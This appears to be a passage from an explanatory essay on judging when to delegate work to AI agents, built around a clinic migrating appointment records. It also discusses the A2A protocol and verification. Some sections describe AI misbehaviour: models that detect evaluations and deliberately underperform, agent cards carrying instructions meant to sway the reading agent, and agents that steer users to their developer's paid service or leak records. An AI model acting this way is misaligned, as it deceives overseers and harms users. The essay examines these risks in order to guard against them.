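The missing login has nothing to do with how good the agent is, and the manager can supply one in minutes. But access also lets an agent do damage. Tomašev and colleagues recommend permissions that cover only the operations a task needs and expire when the task ends. An agent with a read-only login cannot delete old records even if it misunderstands its instructions.

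For the appointment codes, the manager ran two tests that differed only in whether the agent had the clinic's list. The agent got nine codes wrong without the list and none wrong with it, so it had lacked knowledge. If it had still got nine wrong with the list, more information would not have helped, and the manager would have needed a better model or a person to do the translation. The manager can compare the rehearsals of the switch in the same way. When the agent made its own plan, it sometimes copied the records while receptionists were still taking calls, so the latest bookings existed only in the old program. It carried out the manager's plan (close bookings on Saturday evening, copy, check, switch, reopen on Monday) without trouble, so it could do every step but could not be relied on to put the steps in a workable order.

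### How much evidence is enough?

A run of 3,000 records without a mistake only just meets the clinic's requirement. An agent that gets one record in 1,000 wrong has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of converting 3,000 records without an error, so the manager can be fairly confident that the true error rate is no higher than one in 1,000. After 300 perfect records, the same reasoning would rule out only error rates above about 1%, so about 400 of the 40,000 appointments could still be wrong. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*.

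This calculation assumes that errors occur independently across records. But an agent will probably write a conversion program instead of copying records one by one, and a fault in the program may corrupt every home-visit record and no others. If the 3,000 records include no home visits, the test will miss the fault. The manager should therefore make sure the sample includes every kind of appointment, including rare ones.

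Matching appointments with patients is harder because two patients may share a name and a date of birth. The agent got 3% of the doubtful cases wrong, so if the full set contains 600 of them, the manager should expect about 18 errors. A receptionist who spends a minute on each case would need ten hours to check them all. If she catches nine errors in ten, about two remain, which is acceptable, but if she catches only half, nine remain, which is too many. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for approval may start to approve them without thinking. The manager could check how many errors the receptionist catches by mixing in some cases with known errors and counting how many she finds.

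The manager refuses to let the agent delete the old records although it made no mistakes in eight trials. With a uniform prior, eight successes out of eight give an estimated success rate of 9/10, so the next deletion has about a 10% chance of going wrong. The ten good rehearsals of the switch leave a similar risk, about 8%. The decisions differ because of the consequences of failure. Staff can recover lost bookings from the old program as long as it exists, but nobody can recover anything once it is gone.

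Delegating this work would make little sense for a clinic with only 200 appointments, since a receptionist could retype them in a day. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a "complexity floor", below which arranging and checking the delegation takes more effort than it saves.

### Practices that already do part of this

Engineers, medical teachers and lawmakers have each worked out part of such a procedure for their own purposes. The closest match is *interdependence analysis*, which Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed for teams of people and robots. *Coactive Design* (2014) describes the method. A designer breaks the job into small tasks and lists the capacities each requires, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. The designer then records whether each possible performer can do the task alone, can do it but not reliably, can contribute but needs help,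 or cannot do it. The designer also rates what help the other team members could give.

These ratings are meant to help work out what team members need to see, predict and control in one another's work. At the clinic, the agent can match appointments with patients, but not reliably. The receptionist can make the matches more reliable if she can see which details led the agent to choose a patient and can change the match. A screen with only the agent's answer and an approval button would let her do neither. Adding human review is therefore not enough unless someone also designs what the reviewer can see and change.

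In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed that supervisors decide how much review a trainee needs by assessing them on *entrustable professional activities*, which are units of real work, such as admitting a patient to hospital, that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee is ready. Each activity usually calls for several competencies. The supervisor chooses one of five levels for the trainee: only watch, act with the supervisor in the room, act with the supervisor close at hand, act without supervision, or supervise others.

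A clinic could grade an agent in the same way, from proposing changes to working alone overnight, and set a different level for each sub-plan. This is more flexible than a threshold, which an agent either passes or fails. However, ten Cate's supervisors watch whole activities rather than adding up scores for components, because a trainee who has every separate competency may still fail to combine them. In a 2020 article, he and Carrie Chen list integrity and humility alongside capability among the qualities supervisors should consider. Humility includes recognising one's limits and asking for help, which AI agents do unreliably.

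Designers of automated vehicles limit the conditions of use. SAE International, an engineering organisation, defines a vehicle's *operational design domain* as the conditions in which its designers intend the driving system to work. These may include road type, speed, weather and time of day. A car might drive itself only on motorways, in dry weather and below 95 km/h. When the car is about to leave these conditions, the system has to alert the driver to take over or, in more highly automated vehicles, bring the car to a safe state by itself.

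The clinic's manager could define similar limits for the agent and have it stop whenever it meets an appointment code not on the list. A simple program can check this, so the clinic does not depend on the agent's judgement of what it can do. But rain and speed are easier to measure than most of the conditions that affect a language model, and nobody could write a similar check for "unusual request". An operational design domain is also only a statement of what the designers intended. Tests are still needed to show whether the vehicle drives well throughout that domain or only on the motorways where the company tried it out.

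### What the law asks providers to state

The European Union's AI Act uses a comparable idea, the *intended purpose* of a system. This is the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as set out in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documents. For AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, the instructions must also give the accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, the circumstances that could lead to risks, the measures for human oversight, and the computing resources needed. Organisations that use these systems must follow the instructions.

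These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to *The National Law Review* (July 2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A program that moves appointment records would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decides which emergency patients to treat first would.

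Instructions of this kind would give the clinic a good start on steps 2 and 3, since they connect a claim about performance with conditions of use and a test. The clinic would still need to run its own tests, because the provider has never seen its records. The instructions also help less with general-purpose agents, because an intended purpose such as "office work" covers so many tasks that an overall accuracy figure is a poor guide to performance on any one of them.

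### When one agent delegates to another

The clinic's agent might look for help, for example from an agent that specialises in the old booking program. Many agents do this through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), over 150 organisations back the standard, and its first stable version appeared in March 2026. Huawei uses it to let a phone's assistant hand tasks to agents inside apps.

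Every agent that uses the protocol publishes an *agent card*, a file describing what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and can delegate a task without a person arranging it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the protocol, describes a skill as something an agent is "likely to succeed at". For each skill, the provider must enter an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and may add example requests, the file types the agent handles and security requirements. A sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation declares a single skill, described as "Say hi." The standard fields for a skill do not include a success rate or a test result.

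Such a declaration is not evidence of competence, because the provider of a bad agent can write the same thing as the provider of a good one. Suppose that 30% of the agents that claim to move medical records can do it well. A card with this claim leaves the chance at 30%, since every agent in the group has one. Now suppose an independent test passes 90% of the capable agents and 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an agent that has passed is capable is

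(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79.

Cards are still useful for finding candidates, and a company with a reputation to protect may describe its agents carefully. But an agent that chooses a partner by its card alone is like someone who picks an electrician by the sign on the van, because both rely on the provider's own claims.

Providers can sign their cards cryptographically, but *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a study of the protocol's security, explains that a signature is evidence only of who published a card and whether anyone has altered it. A correctly signed card may still exaggerate the agent's abilities, contain tricks to rank above its competitors, or include instructions meant to sway the agent that reads it.

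Authorisation has a similar gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an agent that receives a task through A2A can check the sender's identity but not whether the sender has the legal authority to request the task. If the clinic's agent asks a specialist agent to export every patient's history, the specialist agent can confirm that the request comes from the clinic's agent, but the protocol gives it no way to check whether the clinic allowed that agent to request so much.

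### Verifying what an agent claims

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to prove their competence before they get a task and to prove their results afterwards. A delegating agent would advertise a task and the certificates it requires, and other agents would bid. A respected body might issue a certificate confirming one particular skill, such as translating legal documents. Agents would also collect signed receipts from earlier customers, each confirming that the agent completed a particular task to a given specification. *Beyond DNS* (2025), written before A2A's first stable version, proposes a similar system of signed claims, which outside auditors can check and an issuer can revoke in under a second.

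This is better than a declaration because somebody other than the provider vouches for the skill, and better than a single reputation score because each receipt is for a particular kind of task. Tomašev and colleagues also want the delegating agent to ask about a candidate's current resources, including its budget, workload and how much more text it can take into account. The delegating agent cannot tell from a record of past successes whether the candidate has enough of these today.

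They acknowledge that an agent can cheat by accepting only easy tasks to build a good record, that a competitor can file false complaints, and that one person can create many agents that praise one another. Even an honest receipt for moving appointments at a dentist's office has to count for less when the task is to move appointments at a hospital.

After the work is done, the delegating agent can inspect the result itself, pay an auditor, ask several agents to vote on it, or demand a cryptographic proof. The proof can show that a particular program ran correctly on particular data without revealing the data, which would suit medical records. But it cannot show that the program was the right one. If the conversion program reads all 40,000 appointments as one hour too early, the proof will still confirm that the program ran correctly.

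A2A lacks a standard place for such proofs. Tomašev and colleagues object that an agent's partner can mark a task as completed and the protocol requires no further check. They suggest adding a field in which the delegating agent states in advance what evidence it will accept, such as a signed log of tests. An agent that cannot produce this evidence would have to decline the task before starting. The first stable version of A2A came out a month after they wrote this, and the Agentic AI Foundation's list of its main additions includes signed cards but no proof of completed work.

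Chains of delegation make verification harder. If agent A hires B, and B hires C, A usually has no contract with C and cannot inspect its work. In the proposal, B checks C's result and sends A a signed report. A then has to judge whether B is good at checking, which is a different competence from doing the work. An agent that writes excellent conversion programs may still miss faults in another agent's programs.

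Tomašev and colleagues present a framework without experiments, so it is unknown how much bad delegation these measures would prevent or what they would cost. They worry that the cost could make safety affordable only to wealthier users.

### Why not just try the whole task?

A strong objection is that the clinic should skip the sub-plans and have the agent move all the records on a copy, because tests of separate parts can miss faults that arise between them. For example, if the export gives times in local time and the new program expects universal time, each sub-plan could pass its own test, but all summer appointments at a British clinic would be an hour off. Splitting a task until every part is easy to verify, as in contract-first decomposition, does not prevent this unless somebody also checks the whole.

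Components also affect one another, so the remedy for one gap can open another. The clinic's list of codes might run to 80 pages, and an agent that has to keep it in context may stop following the instruction to remove nothing. Experiments with different harnesses have shown that extra resources can make results worse, so step 5 ends with another test, which should cover the whole job with all the remedies in place.

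Research on hiring does not settle which kind of test predicts performance better, since work samples rank first in older estimates but not in newer ones. However, whole trials can be repeated many times with an AI system, which job applicants would seldom agree to before being hired. A clinic can copy its records and have an agent repeat the entire move 20 times in a weekend.

When a realistic trial is easy and safe to run, it therefore makes sense to start with one and use the component tests to explain any failure. If 19 of 20 trial moves succeed, the manager needs to investigate only the one that failed. Component tests become more important when a full trial would take months, when the task happens only once, or when the trial itself could do harm. They also help a trustor predict success at a new task from abilities measured on other tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did with their profiles.

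Neither kind of test is much use if its conditions differ from real ones. During a trial on a copy, receptionists don't change bookings halfway through and patients don't ring to complain. The agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which models deliberately underperformed. The clinic can reduce both problems by running the old and new programs side by side for a week and comparing them every evening.

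Updates are harder to deal with, because a certificate issued in July may not apply to the agent after an update. Repeating every test each time would be expensive, so the manager could keep a small set of the most revealing cases (the home visits, the patients with the same name, the change to summer time) and run it automatically whenever something changes. If the agent fails one, the clinic can go back to the full procedure. For a move that takes one weekend, it is simpler to ask the provider to keep the same version until Monday.

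### Competence trust and alignment trust

An agent could pass all of these tests and still be a bad choice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *competence trust*, a user's belief that an assistant is able to do what it is supposed to do, from *alignment trust*, the belief that it will act in accordance with the user's interests and values and not, for example, put its developer's profits first.

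The distinction resembles the one between what a trustee can do and what it will do, which *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) expresses in a formal logic. But alignment differs slightly from willingness. The clinic's agent may willingly move all the records but store them in its developer's expensive storage service when a free one would do.

Competence alone does not justify delegation, because the same abilities can serve good or bad ends. An agent that can find, convert and send 40,000 records without an error can also send them to someone who has no right to them. If an agent's aims conflict with the clinic's, greater competence makes it more dangerous, because a clumsy agent that tried this might fail or leave obvious traces.

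The two kinds of trust also require different evidence. The manager can measure competence by counting errors, but an agent whose aims conflict with the clinic's may make no errors in a test where doing the job well also serves its own aims. A test of alignment has to create a conflict between those aims, for instance by giving the agent a chance to recommend its developer's paid service, but the agent may recognise that it is being tested. Users therefore also have to consider how the developer earns its money, what it does with their data and whether anyone independent checks its claims.

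Even a failure can be hard to classify. Tomašev and colleagues argue that when agents delegate to other agents, people can see too little of the work to tell incompetence from malice. Limiting an agent's access helps with both. For example, an agent that moves appointments needs only a patient number and a time. If it never receives patients' addresses, it can't leak them by mistake or take them on purpose.
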